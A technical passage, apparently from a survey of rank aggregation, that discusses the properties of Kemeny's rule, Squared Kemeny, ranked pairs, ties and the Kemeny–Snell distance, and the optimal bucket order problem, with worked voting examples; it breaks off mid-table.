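Condorcet's complaint about Jack anticipates a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The theorem concerns *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that the order of two items in the result depend only on how the voters order those two. With three or more items, no rule can satisfy this requirement, return a ranking for every profile, respect unanimous preferences and avoid having a dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail.

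Kemeny's rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Condorcet's example of 60 voters, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the Kemeny ranking is b, c, a. If c drops out, only the vote between a and b remains and a comes first, so the order of a and b reverses even though no voter has changed their mind about them.

Young points out that Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker condition. An *interval* of a ranking is a set of items that stand next to one another. *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the items in any interval to keep their order when we delete everything outside it and apply the rule again. In the example, c stands between b and a, so b and a don't form an interval. The intervals b, c and c, a keep their order when we delete the third item.

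Kemeny's rule always satisfies this. If some other order of an interval had a lower score on its own, using that order inside the full ranking would lower the full ranking's score too, because pairs with an item outside the interval would not change. This is impossible, since a Kemeny ranking already has the lowest possible score.

In practice, Kemeny's rule protects against some kinds of manipulation. In Young's example, 100 voters compare three serious options. They prefer a to b by 51 to 49, a to c by 54 to 46 and b to c by 68 to 32. Borda's rule ranks these b, a, c. If a strategist adds three weak options that each lose to all of the serious ones, the Borda order of the serious options reverses to c, a, b. The Kemeny ranking of the three is a, b, c with or without the additions. More generally, under Kemeny's rule, adding items that end up at the bottom cannot change the order above them,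 and adding attractive but impossible items that end up at the top cannot change the order below them. The protection fails when the new item lands in the middle, as c does among Condorcet's 60 voters, and nobody can be sure in advance where an item will land.

Local independence can also replace the Condorcet condition in the theorem. Young shows that Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats voters alike and items alike, respects unanimous preferences, and satisfies reinforcement and local independence. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) gives a version of local independence that covers only the deletion of the first or last item. This version is effectively as strong, since repeated deletions at the two ends can isolate any interval of the ranking.

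### Cloned items

Two items are *clones* if they appear next to each other on every ballot. Independence of clones requires that adding or removing a clone make no real difference to the result. In P, b and c are clones. Without c, a beats b by 3 to 2. Every voter ranks c below b, but adding c makes b the winner under Borda's rule and Squared Kemeny, so a party could gain by entering a second, weaker candidate.

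Kemeny's rule also fails the test, though not in P. Among Condorcet's 60 voters, the margins are 6 for more police (a) over longer sentences (b), 24 for b over training for ex-convicts (c) and 10 for c over a. The Kemeny ranking is therefore b, c, a, which overrules only the margin of 6. Suppose someone adds a second, nearly identical proposal for longer sentences, and every voter ranks it just below b. Ranking both proposals above a now overrules two margins of 6, or 12 in total, while ranking a above c still overrules only 10. The new Kemeny ranking is a, the two proposals for longer sentences, then c, so adding the duplicate makes longer sentences lose first place.

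Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule resist clones, and *Independence of Approximate Clones* notes that most other well-studied rules for ranked ballots do not. Ranked pairs had to be refined in 1989 because its original definition did not resist clones. In the example, ranked pairs accepts the margins of 24 and 10 before it gets to the margin of 6, with or without the extra proposal. It considers margins one at a time and never adds them up, so duplicates carry no extra weight.

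| Rule | What it uses | Extended Condorcet | Reinforcement | Local independence | Independence of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | margins, added up | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Borda | each item's total pairwise votes | no | yes | no | no |
| Copeland | the winner of each pair | yes | no | no | no |
| Slater | the winner of each pair | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs | margins, largest first | yes | no | yes | yes |
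| Schulze | the smallest margin in each chain | yes | no | no | yes |
| Squared Kemeny | whole ballots | no | yes | no | no |

No rule that respects unanimity and treats all voters alike and all items alike can have a "yes" in all four columns. By Young's version of the theorem, Kemeny's rule is the only such rule that satisfies both reinforcement and local independence, but clones can change its result. The choice between Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs therefore depends largely on whether merged electorates or duplicate items are the bigger concern. Skating judges rank a fixed list of skaters, so nobody can enter a duplicate to affect the result. Clones are a real danger in an election with open nominations or among web pages that copy one another.

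### Voters who stay home and voters who misreport

Under some rules, voters can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. This is called the *no-show paradox*. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that picks a single winner, and always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, has this defect once there are at least four candidates and enough voters.

Under Kemeny's rule, people can get a worse winner by voting, and 19 voters are enough to show this. Suppose six voters submit a, b, c, d; four submit c, b, d, a; three submit b, d, a, c; and three submit d, a, b, c. The only Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, d, which overrules only the majority for d over a, whose margin is 4. If three more people vote d, a, b, c, that margin grows to 7, while the margins for a over b and for c over d total 6. The Kemeny ranking becomes b, d, a, c, which overrules those two majorities instead. The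 winner changes from a to b, although the three new voters prefer a to b.

The three get a ranking closer to their ballot by voting. Their ballot disagrees with a, b, c, d on three pairs but with b, d, a, c on only two. Under Kemeny's rule, voting never moves the resulting ranking further from a voter's ballot. A new ballot raises each ranking's score by its distance from that ranking, so one ranking can overtake another only if it is closer to the new ballot. Lederer and colleagues prove the same property for Squared Kemeny. The paradox is therefore an objection to using a Kemeny ranking only to find a winner.

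Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings, under the usual assumption that they prefer a result at a smaller Kendall tau distance from their true ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) gives an example with five voters, whose true rankings are a, b, c, d; c, d, a, b; d, b, a, c; b, c, d, a; and a, d, c, b. The Kemeny ranking is d, a, b, c, at distance 4 from the fourth voter's ranking. If that voter swaps b and c on the ballot, the result becomes c, d, a, b, at distance 3 from their true ranking.

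With three items or fewer, Kemeny's rule never gives a voter a reason to misreport, given a suitable way of breaking ties. Lederer proves that no rule can treat voters equally, respect unanimous preferences and leave nobody a reason to misreport if there are four items and a multiple of four voters, or at least five items and an even number of voters. The proof relies on a computer search of two small cases, and a proof-checking program verified the whole theorem. Rules with all three properties do exist for four items and three or five voters. But Lederer also shows that with four items and at least three voters, any rule that follows the majorities whenever they contain no cycle will sometimes give a voter a reason to misreport. This covers Kemeny's rule and the other Condorcet methods discussed here.

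Kemeny's rule does offer a partial guarantee against misreporting, which Lederer credits to Bossert and Sprumont (2014). A ranking lies *between* two others if it agrees with them on every pair where they agree. Under Kemeny's rule, a voter cannot, by misreporting, replace the honest result with another ranking that lies between that result and the voter's true ranking. Suppose L is such a ranking and K is the honest result. The true ballot is closer to L than to K by the full distance between K and L, and no ballot can favor L over K by more than that. So if L lost to K with the honest ballot, it also loses with any other ballot, leaving ties aside.

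A manipulator therefore can't gain on some pairs without losing on others. In the example, the fourth voter got c above both d and a, as they wanted, but lost their preferred order of b above c. This protection matters less if a voter only wants c near the top and doesn't mind losing the other pair. Lederer and colleagues show that squared Kemeny lacks even this protection.

Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by misreporting, comparing the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the voter's true ranking before and after. Under Kemeny's rule, misreporting multiplies this number by roughly n(n − 1)/2, the total number of pairs, in the worst case. Under Borda's rule this factor has no limit, because a voter who agrees with the honest result on no pairs can still gain some. These are worst cases, and a manipulator also needs to know the other ballots.

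### Minorities and Squared Kemeny

If more than half the voters submit the same ranking, Kemeny's rule returns that ranking, whatever the others submit. This follows from the Condorcet condition, since that ranking agrees with a majority on every pair. People may want this in an election, but Lederer and colleagues argue that it disqualifies the rule in other settings. In their example, a traveler asks a booking site to sort hotels 60 percent by price, 30 percent by reviews and 10 percent by location. If Kemeny's rule uses these percentages to weight the three rankings, it sorts the hotels by price alone.

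Under Kemeny's rule, a ranking can dominate with less than half the weight. The same paper ranks 25 cities with a weight of 40 percent on income per head, 30 percent on air quality and 30 percent on sunshine. The first seven cities in the Kemeny ranking are the seven richest, in order of income. Dublin is fourth, although it is the least sunny of the 25. Squared Kemeny moves Dublin down to eleventh and sunny Dubai up from eleventh to fifth.

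When there are only two different input rankings, Squared Kemeny splits the pairs on which they disagree in proportion to their weights, up to rounding. For six hotels in New Haven, the order by price and the order by review score disagree on ten pairs. With 70 percent of the weight on price, Squared Kemeny agrees with the price order on seven of these pairs and with the review order on three, while Kemeny's rule agrees with the price order on all ten. In P, the two rankings disagree on two pairs, and the minority ranking has 40 percent of the weight. Its share is 0.8 of a pair, which rounds to one, so Squared Kemeny agrees with it on one pair and returns b, a, c.

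Lederer and colleagues prove a theorem that mirrors Young and Levenglick's but replaces the Condorcet condition with this proportional behavior. They show that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that is neutral, satisfies reinforcement, divides disagreements between two rankings in proportion to their weights, and is continuous, which means that a large enough group can always ensure that the result is among its own preferred rankings. Kemeny's rule is also neutral and satisfies reinforcement, so the choice between the two depends on whether majority rule or proportional influence is wanted.

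With more than two input rankings, Squared Kemeny can fail to represent each one in proportion to its weight, which is the purpose of the rule. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives an example with five items and four rankings, weighted 10, 30, 30 and 30 percent. Five items form ten pairs, so the output should agree with the 10 percent ranking on at least one pair. Squared Kemeny instead returns the exact reverse of that ranking. The same paper proposes the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, which fills the places from the top. At each step it picks the item with the most Borda points, then reduces the weight of each input ranking according to how much it contributed to that choice, so rankings that have had little influence count for more later. The output agrees with every input ranking on at least its proportional share of all pairs, rounded down.

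These methods suit lists that should reflect several criteria or tastes. They are less suitable when the ballots are noisy estimates of one true order, where a Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be the true order. A minority's ranking is then evidence to weigh against the other ballots, and there is no reason to give it a share of the result.

### Why rank everything?

Many groups need only a winner, and for them it is hard to see why disagreements about the lower places should influence who comes first. *The Unavailable Candidate Model* (Lu and Boutilier, 2010) gives one reason for wanting the whole list. A hiring committee ranks the applicants before it knows who will accept an offer, then makes offers in that order until someone accepts. American hospitals also need a ranking, because the program that matches them with new doctors requires each hospital to submit one.

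In one model, each candidate is unavailable with the same probability p, independently of the others. The group takes the highest available candidate in its ranking, and a voter is dissatisfied unless that candidate is their favorite among those available. The best ranking minimizes the average number of dissatisfied voters.

If p is 0, everyone is available and only first place matters, so the best ranking starts with the candidate who has the most first places, as in plurality voting. If p is close to 1, hardly anyone is available. Voters can disagree about the choice only when at least two candidates are left. The probability that only a given pair is left is p^(n − 2) × (1 − p)². Cases with three or more candidates are much rarer, because their probability has a further factor of 1 − p. When two candidates are left, the dissatisfied voters are those who order the pair differently from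 the ranking. Adding up these voters over all pairs gives the Kemeny score, so for p close enough to 1 every best ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

Three ballots show the change from one extreme to the other: a, b, c, d; c, b, a, d; and d, b, a, c. Item b is the Condorcet winner but nobody's first choice. The rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, c, d give different results only when a and b are both available. Choosing a then always pleases the first voter. Choosing b pleases the second voter only if c is unavailable and the third only if d is unavailable, each with probability p, so it pleases 2p voters on average. Putting b first is therefore better than putting a first only if p is above one half.

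The result is a narrow justification of Kemeny's rule. Lu and Boutilier's sufficient condition requires p to be above about 0.968 for five voters and three candidates, and above about 0.9995 for five voters and ten candidates. These values are far higher than a hiring committee would expect. For small p, a Kemeny ranking can leave nearly twice as many voters dissatisfied as the best ranking, although in simulations with four to nine candidates and p = 0.3 it was at most about 14 percent worse.

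The model also shows how one might adjust the rule to its purpose. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) studies a version of Kemeny's rule that counts a disagreement for each set of up to k items in which a voter's favorite differs from the ranking's. With k = 2 this is Kemeny's rule. With larger k, first places count for more, as they do in the model when most candidates are likely to be available. For k of at least 3, the rule is still neutral and satisfies reinforcement, so by Young and Levenglick's theorem it must violate the Condorcet condition, and it does not always put the Condorcet winner first.

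## Allowing ties: what a tie costs

Kemeny's rule returns a strict ranking even when most voters see no difference between two items. To let it return a bucket order, we need a distance between bucket orders and ballots. The Kendall tau distance is unsuitable because it counts only the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, so a pair tied in either ranking adds nothing. A single bucket holding all the items would then be at distance 0 from every ballot and would always be an optimal result.

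The Kendall tau distance is also no longer a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. The ranking a | b is at distance 0 from the tie, and the tie is at distance 0 from b | a, but a | b and b | a are at distance 1 from each other.

### The penalty p

*Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* (Fagin, Kumar, Mahdian, Sivakumar and Vee, 2004; journal version 2006) describes how this problem arises in databases, where sorting a catalog by a field with few distinct values produces many ties. Sorting hotels by number of stars, for example, gives at most five buckets, however many hotels there are.

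Their remedy is to charge for ties. A pair costs 1 if the two rankings put it in opposite orders. It costs p, a number from 0 to 1, if one ranking ties the pair and the other orders it. A pair costs nothing if the rankings agree on it, which includes the case where both tie it. The distance is the total over all pairs:

K^(p) = (pairs in opposite orders) + p × (pairs tied in exactly one of the rankings).

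*Beyond Kemeny rank aggregation* (Akbari and Escobedo, 2023) compares the rankings a | b | c d and b c d | a. The first puts a before b, c and d, and the second puts a after them, which adds 3 to the distance. Only the second ranking ties b with c and b with d, and each of these pairs adds p. Both rankings tie c with d, which adds nothing, so the distance is 3 + 2p.

The measure is a metric, meaning that it obeys the usual laws of distance, when p is between 1/2 and 1. Two items are enough to show why p must be at least 1/2. The distance from a | b to b | a is 1 directly and 2p through the tie, so if p were below 1/2, the detour would be shorter than the direct route, which a metric does not allow.

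For 0 < p < 1/2, K^(p) is a near metric. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, proved that two definitions of a near metric are equivalent. The first requires the distance between two rankings to be at most a constant multiple of the total length of any path between them through other rankings. The second requires the measure to stay between two positive constant multiples of a true metric. The second is easy to check here, because K^(1/2) is a metric and K^(p) always lies between 2p K^(1/2) and K^(1/2). At p = 0 the lower bound becomes zero, and the measure is no longer a near metric.

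One can also do without p and break the ties instead. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) studies two ways to do this. The nearest neighbor distance breaks the ties in both rankings to bring them as close together as possible. It suits voters who would accept any order that doesn't contradict their own preferences, but it equals K^(0) and has the same defects. The Hausdorff distance breaks the ties in one ranking to make the distance as large as possible, given that the other ranking's ties are then broken to make it as small as possible. It does the same with the roles exchanged and keeps the larger result. The Hausdorff distance is a metric, and it equals the number of opposite pairs plus the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking or only in the second, whichever is larger.

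For a | b | c d and b c d | a, the nearest neighbor distance is 3, K^(1/2) is 4 and the Hausdorff distance is 5. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves that the metrics it proposes, including K^(1/2) and the Hausdorff distance, are within constant multiples of one another. Switching between these metrics therefore changes the total distance by at most a constant factor, but it can change which ranking has the lowest total.

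### Why Kemeny and Snell charge half

Kemeny's conditions for a distance also apply to rankings with ties, and they determine p, as he and J. Laurie Snell proved in a 1962 book. The decisive condition is that distances add up when one ranking lies between two others. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, define "between" for rankings with ties. If two rankings agree on a pair, any ranking between them must treat the pair the same way. If one orders the pair and the other ties it, a ranking between them may follow either one. If they put the pair in opposite orders, a ranking between them may order the pair either way or tie it.

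With two items, then, the tie lies between a | b and b | a, and its distances to these two rankings must add up to the distance between them. Swapping the names a and b turns one strict ranking into the other and leaves the tie unchanged. Since renaming the items must not change any distance, the tie is exactly halfway between the two. Kemeny and Snell set the smallest positive distance at 1, so the tie is at distance 1 from each strict ranking, and the strict rankings are at distance 2 from each other. Dividing by 2 to match the scale of the Kendall tau distance gives p = 1/2. The *Kemeny–Snell distance* here means K^(1/2).

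The same argument works for larger buckets. Three swaps of neighbors turn a | b | c into c | b | a. Each swap adds 2 to the distance in Kemeny and Snell's unit, so the two rankings are 6 apart. The single bucket a b c lies between them, and it is equally far from both because exchanging the names a and c turns one ranking into the other and leaves the bucket unchanged. Its distance from a | b | c is therefore 3, or 1 for each of its three tied pairs.

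Mirkin and Fenner reach the same distance without axioms. They write a ranking as the set of all true statements of the form "x is at least as high as y". For two items, a | b gives one such statement, b | a gives the opposite one, and a tie gives both. The distance between two rankings is the number of statements that appear in only one of their sets. A pair of items therefore adds 2 if the rankings put it in opposite orders and 1 if only one of them ties it, which are Kemeny and Snell's costs.

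The case for 1/2 depends on the assumption that a tie is halfway between two opposite orders. One could also treat a tie as a separate claim about the items, as different from a | b as b | a is. *Rank aggregation with ties* (Brancotte, Yang and colleagues, 2015), which compares many algorithms for the problem, gives a tie against an order the same penalty as two opposite orders, so p = 1. The distance between two rankings is then the number of pairs on which they differ in any way. This is still a metric, but distances no longer add up through a tie, because a | b and b | a are each at distance 1 from the tie and also at distance 1 from each other.

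### When a tie is the cheapest choice

The *median ranking with ties* is the bucket order with the lowest sum of Kemeny–Snell distances to the voters' rankings. To see when it contains a tie, take one pair by itself. Suppose n1 voters put a above b, n2 put b above a, and t tie them, with n1 at least as large as n2. A result with a above b costs n2 + pt, since it contradicts n2 voters and breaks the tie of t others. A tie costs p(n1 + n2). The tie is cheaper when

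p(n1 + n2) < n2 + pt.

At p = 1/2 this simplifies to n1 − n2 < t, so the result ties the pair when the margin is smaller than the number of voters who tie it. At p = 1 it simplifies to n1 < t, so the voters who tie the pair must outnumber each of the other two groups.

Take ten voters, of whom four put a above b, three put b above a and three tie them.

| Result for the pair | Cost | At p = 1/2 | At p = 1 |
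|---|---|---|---|
| a above b | 3 + 3p | 4.5 | 6 |
| a tied with b | 7p | 3.5 | 7 |
| b above a | 4 + 3p | 5.5 | 7 |

With p = 1/2 the tie wins, because the margin of 1 is less than the number of voters who tied the pair, 3. With p = 1 the order a above b wins, because four voters chose that order and three tied the pair. The result changes at p = 3/4.

If the ten voters are lined up by their opinion of the pair, with the four who prefer a on the left, the three who tie in the middle and the three who prefer b on the right, the fifth and sixth voters are in the middle of the line, and both tie the pair. At p = 1/2, the result with the smallest total penalty for a single pair is always the opinion of the voter in the middle. So a goes above b only if more than half of the voters put it there, counting those who tie the pair in the total. Akbari and Escobedo call this a decisive majority. At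 p = 1, the result with the smallest total penalty is the most common of the three opinions, as in plurality voting.

If a voter with a strict preference would rather see a tie than the opposite order, p = 1/2 is the better model, because p = 1 penalizes both equally. If the aim is to reproduce as many of the voters' statements as possible, p = 1 does that directly.

### Strict votes have a strict median

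If no voter ties any items and p is at least 1/2, some best result has no ties either. To prove this, take a best result that contains a bucket of two or more items, and replace the bucket with its items in any strict order or in the reverse of that order. Neither replacement changes the cost of any pair with at least one item outside the bucket.

For each pair a, b inside the bucket, one of the two orders contradicts the n2 voters who prefer b to a, and the other contradicts the n1 voters who prefer a to b. No voter ties the pair, so the two costs add up to m, the number of voters, and their average is m/2. The tie costs pm, which is at least m/2. Summed over all pairs in the bucket, the average cost of the two orders is therefore no higher than the cost of the bucket, so at least one of the orders costs no more than the bucket. Replacing every bucket with such an order gives a strict ranking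 that is at least as good as the original.

When p is greater than 1/2, every best result is a strict ranking. At p = 1/2, a best result can contain ties, but some strict ranking is always equally good. If two voters submit a, b, c and c, b, a, every pair costs 1 whether the result orders it or ties it, so all 13 bucket orders of the three items have the same total cost.

Therefore, if the ballots are strict, allowing ties in the output of Kemeny's rule does not lower the best possible score. The three ballots of profile Q form a cycle that favors no item, but they are still its median rankings when ties are allowed. Each ballot scores 4, while a three-way tie scores 4.5, or 1.5 for each of the three pairs.

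Romano and colleagues give a simple example from earlier work by D'Ambrosio and others. If 51 of 100 judges prefer a to b and 49 prefer b to a, the median puts a above b. The optimal bucket order ties them, because the bucket order problem ties any pair considered alone whenever both shares are between 1/4 and 3/4.

A tie in the median ranking therefore reflects ties on the ballots rather than disagreement among the voters, and a fairly small number of tied ballots is enough to produce one. Suppose that of 10,000 voters, 4,950 prefer a to b, 4,550 prefer b to a and 500 tie them. The margin of 400 is less than 500, so the median ties the pair. If those 500 voters had split evenly between a and b, the margin would still be 400, but the median would put a above b.

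Someone who wants disagreement to produce ties could choose p below 1/2. With strict ballots, a tie then gives a single pair the lowest total penalty whenever the minority's share is greater than p. In profile P, where three voters submit a, b, c and two submit b, c, a, the result at p = 0.3 is a b | c, which ties a and b ahead of c. Its total penalty is 3.5, compared with 4 for a, b, c. The drawbacks are that K^(0.3) is only a near metric and that someone has to choose p instead of deriving it from axioms.

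### Tau-x and the combined input matrix

Statisticians often measure agreement between two rankings with a correlation coefficient instead of a distance. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two strict rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Its standard extension to ties, tau-b, gives a tied pair the score 0. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018) note in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* that the correlation of the all-tied ranking with itself is then 0/0, which is undefined.

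In 2002 Emond and Mason replaced the score 0 by a positive statement of agreement. In their coefficient, *tau-x*, the score matrix of a ranking has the entry 1 for (a, b) if a is above b or tied with it, and −1 if a is below b. A tie therefore has a 1 in both directions, much like the two statements in Mirkin and Fenner's set. Multiplying two score matrices entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by n(n − 1) gives tau-x. In effect, each pair contributes 1 if the rankings agree on it, 0 if only one of them ties it and −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and tau-x is the average of these contributions. Since the corresponding costs are 0, 1/2 and 1,

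tau-x = 1 − 2 × (Kemeny–Snell distance) / (number of pairs).

A bucket order that minimizes the total distance to the voters thus also has the highest average tau-x.

The *combined input matrix* is the sum of all the voters' score matrices. Its entry for (a, b) is the number of voters who put a above b or tie them, minus the number who put b above a. For the ten voters split 4, 3 and 3, the entry for (a, b) is 7 − 3 = 4 and the entry for (b, a) is 6 − 4 = 2.

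Romano and colleagues show how to compare results using this matrix alone. A tied pair adds nothing to the cost, and putting a above b adds the entry for (b, a). For the ten voters, putting a above b costs 2, putting b above a costs 4 and the tie costs 0. These are twice the differences between the costs in the table above. For a single pair, a tie is best when both entries are positive, and separating the items lowers the cost only when one entry is negative.

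The pair order matrix cannot replace the combined input matrix here, because its entries for a pair are the same whether two voters disagree about the pair or both tie it. The combined input matrix has entries 0 and 0 if they disagree, so every result for the pair is equally good, and 2 and 2 if they both tie it, so a tie is best.

It may be impossible to combine the best choice for each pair into one bucket order. Mirkin and Fenner tested the median on a rating scale, which they split into yes-or-no questions. With four items graded from a, the best, to d, the worst, the questions give three ballots: a | b c d, a b | c d and a b c | d. Two ballots tie a with b, two tie b with c and two tie c with d, so a tie is best for each of these neighboring pairs. But two ballots put a above c, two put b above d, and all three put a above d. No bucket order can tie every neighboring pair and separate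 the others.

The median is a b | c d, with a total distance of 3, while the original scale a | b | c | d has a total of 4. Mirkin and Fenner find that with longer scales, too, the median is one of the splits near the middle, not the scale that produced the ballots. The ballots don't contradict one another, and together they separate all four items, but the median keeps only one of the three distinctions. Mirkin and Fenner conclude that the rule is rather insensitive and needs to be used alongside more sensitive methods. Changing p does not help in this example, since each total is p times the number of pairs tied in only one of the two rankings being compared.

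### Items that a voter left unranked

Blank lines on a ballot matter more when the result may contain ties. They can be treated as unjudged, as tied for last, or as last in an unknown order. These three conventions put different pairs into the combined input matrix, but the algorithms that work on the matrix stay the same.

Suppose 90 people rank a popular film and leave a little-known one blank, while 10 others rank both and prefer the little-known one. If blanks count as unjudged, the little-known film wins by 10 to 0. Under either of the other conventions it loses by 90 to 10, so the result also reflects how many people ranked each film.

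The two conventions that place blanks last always give the same result when the ranking must be strict, because a tie on a ballot adds the same penalty whichever way the result orders the pair. When the result may contain ties, the two conventions can give very different results, as in the Oakland school director election. The table gives the entries of the combined input matrix for each pair of candidates, in both directions.

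| Pair | Votes for and against | Ranked neither | Entries if blanks tie for last | Entries if their order is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson, Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 1,846 | 2,102 and 1,590 | 256 and −256 |
| Resnick, Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 2,327 | 2,926 and 1,728 | 599 and −599 |
| Manigo, Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 3,740 | 3,788 and 3,692 | 48 and −48 |

If blanks tie for last, all the entries are positive, and the median ties all three candidates. No candidate has a decisive majority over another, which would take 13,217 of the 26,432 ballots. If the order of the blanks is unknown, no voter ties any candidates, and the median is the strict ranking Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo. The entries under the two conventions differ by exactly the number of voters who ranked neither candidate, as Romano and colleagues prove in general. They object that treating blanks as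 tied for last rewards tying items that few voters ranked, whatever the voters' preferences. The objection seems right in Oakland, since a voter who names only Hutchinson has not claimed that Resnick and Manigo are equally good.

Ignoring every pair that includes a blank has a different drawback, because it gives more influence to voters who rank more items. Yoo and colleagues construct an example with eleven judges and five items. Ten judges compare only two items each. Two of them put a above b, two put b above c, three put c above d, two put d above e, and one puts b above e. The eleventh judge ranks all five items e, d, c, b, a. All ten of the others agree with the ranking a, b, c, d, e, and for each pair of neighbors in that ranking, more judges support the order than oppose it.

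The two medians, however, are the rankings e, c, d, a, b and c, d, e, a, b. Both put c above b, although two of the three judges who compared these items prefer b. The eleventh judge made half of the twenty comparisons.

Yoo and colleagues correct this by dividing each judge's distance by the number of pairs the judge compared, so each judge contributes between 0 and 1. The ranking a, b, c, d, e then has a total of 1, all of it from the eleventh judge. Any other ranking reverses or ties at least one pair of neighbors, which adds at least 1 from the judges who compared only that pair, and its total is higher. Yoo and colleagues warn that without such a correction, review sites would reward people for rating as many products as possible.

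Whether the correction is an improvement depends on what the rankings are for. If they are votes, each judge should probably have the same total influence, which the correction provides. If they are evidence about a true order, as in Condorcet's model, each comparison is a separate observation of equal quality. In that case, the eleventh judge supplied half of the evidence, and dividing by ten discards most of that judge's contribution.

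## The optimal bucket order problem

With strict ballots, the median ranking with ties never needs a tie, however evenly the voters split. Gionis, Mannila and colleagues (2006), in *Algorithms for discovering bucket orders from data*, posed a problem in which disagreement alone can produce one. Its input is a pair order matrix C, and its output is a bucket order, which has a matrix B of its own with entries 1, 0.5 and 0. The *optimal bucket order* is the one that minimizes

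D(B, C) = sum over all u and v of |B(u, v) − C(u, v)|.

The sum covers the whole table, so it counts each pair of items twice, once in each direction. In profile P, three voters submit a, b, c and two submit b, c, a, so the shares are 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for a over c and 1 for b over c. The ranking a, b, c differs from these shares by 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so D = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With three items we can check all 13 bucket orders, but in general the problem is NP-hard.

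### Where the matrices come from

The entries of a pair order matrix can come from sources other than ballots. Aledo, Gámez and Rosete (2018), in *Approaching Rank Aggregation Problems by using Evolution Strategies*, accept any such matrix and interpret an entry as the probability that one item precedes another. They list uses in dating archaeological finds, combining the browsing patterns of visitors to web portals, and ordering labels from click data. Some of their test matrices come from film ratings, where each user's star ratings give a bucket order with at most five buckets, covering only the films that user rated.

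The fossil sites are the clearest case of a strict order overfitting. Mannila and Puolamäki, two of the four people who posed the problem, also worked on the sampling method that orders European mammal sites by age. Its best-documented matrix covers 124 sites and 139 genera. Puolamäki and colleagues went beyond the most likely ordering, which would put each of the 7,626 pairs of sites in a definite order. When about half the sampled orderings place one site before the other, that definite order reflects an accident of the fitting rather than the fossils.

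The matrix has a second block that the method cannot order, besides the one from the period when the mammals changed little. It covers the later Pliocene and early Pleistocene, when the mammals changed quickly. The model assumes that each genus has one unbroken lifetime, but warm and cold periods alternated then, and the animals characteristic of each came and went. The later sites may also be too close in age to separate. A tie between two sites therefore means that the method could not order them, and they may still differ in age.

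Shares near one half can also come from the computation. Puolamäki and colleagues ran their sampler 100 times from different starting points and kept the eight runs that fitted best. The rejected runs typically contained blocks of sites in reverse order. Pooling them with the good runs would have moved the shares within those blocks toward one half, and a bucket order might then have tied sites that can be ordered from the fossils.

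### The distance to the average voter

To compare this problem with Kemeny's rule, take one pair of items, a and b. Give each voter the number 1 for putting a above b, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for putting b above a. The share of a over b is the average of these numbers. The result also has a number for the pair, which is 1, 1/2 or 0. The median ranking and the optimal bucket order use them differently:

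- median ranking: the average of |result − voter| over all voters;
- optimal bucket order: |result − average voter|.

If the result puts a above b, its number is 1 and no voter's number is higher. All the differences have the same sign, so it makes no difference whether we average before or after taking absolute values. The same holds if the result puts b above a. A strict ranking with Kemeny score K therefore has

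D = 2K / m,

which for a, b, c in P is 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. If we forbid ties in the result, the optimal bucket orders are exactly the Kemeny rankings.

If the result ties the pair, its number is 1/2, and voters on opposite sides of it cancel out in the average. In P, every voter is 1/2 away from a tie between a and b, but the average voter, at 0.6, is only 0.1 away. In general, suppose n1 voters put a above b and n2 put b above a. A tie adds (n1 + n2)/2 to the total Kemeny–Snell distance, but in the same units it adds only |n1 − n2|/2 to the bucket order's cost. The difference is the smaller of n1 and n2, so

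D = (2/m) × (total Kemeny–Snell distance − sum of the smaller counts over the tied pairs).

The penalty for tying a pair is thus reduced by the size of the minority. It is not reduced if the voters are unanimous on the pair, and it falls to zero if they are evenly split.

### The thresholds of 1/4 and 3/4

Suppose a has a share s of at least 1/2 against b. Putting a above b gives an error of 1 − s relative to that share, and tying them gives an error of s − 1/2. The tie has the smaller error when s is below 3/4, and the errors are equal at 3/4. By symmetry, a pair considered alone is best tied when its share is between 1/4 and 3/4.

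When each pair is considered alone, the optimal bucket order places a above b only if the voters who rank a above b outnumber those who rank b above a by more than half the total number of voters. The median ranking places a above b if more than half the voters do. If 100 voters split 74 to 26 in favor of a, the optimal bucket order therefore ties the pair, while the median ranking places a above b. The optimal bucket order also ties every pair that the median ranking ties.

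With strict ballots, the tie penalty p = 1/4 gives the same threshold. But that penalty adds the equivalent of 1/4 of the voters for every tie, while D adds nothing for tying a pair split 50 to 50 and the equivalent of half the voters for tying a unanimous one.

Rounding every entry of C to the nearest of 0, 1/2 and 1 gives what Aledo, Gámez and Rosete (2025), in *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings*, call the *utopian matrix*. No bucket order can be closer to C than this matrix, so its distance from C is a lower bound. The utopian matrix is often not the matrix of a bucket order, but when it is, that bucket order is optimal. On 14 datasets with 3 to 24 items from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, the best bucket order their search found reached the lower bound in five cases, and its distance from C was on average 13 percent above the bound.

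No bucket order reaches the bound for P, because choosing the best option for each pair separately would mean tying a with b, tying a with c and putting b above c, which is impossible. The table gives D for four of the 13 bucket orders, and the total Kemeny–Snell distance, which the median ranking minimizes. Profile Q has the three ballots a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b.

| Bucket order | P: D | P: total distance to voters | Q: D | Q: total distance to voters |
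|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b, then c | 1.6 | 4 | 2.67 | 4 |
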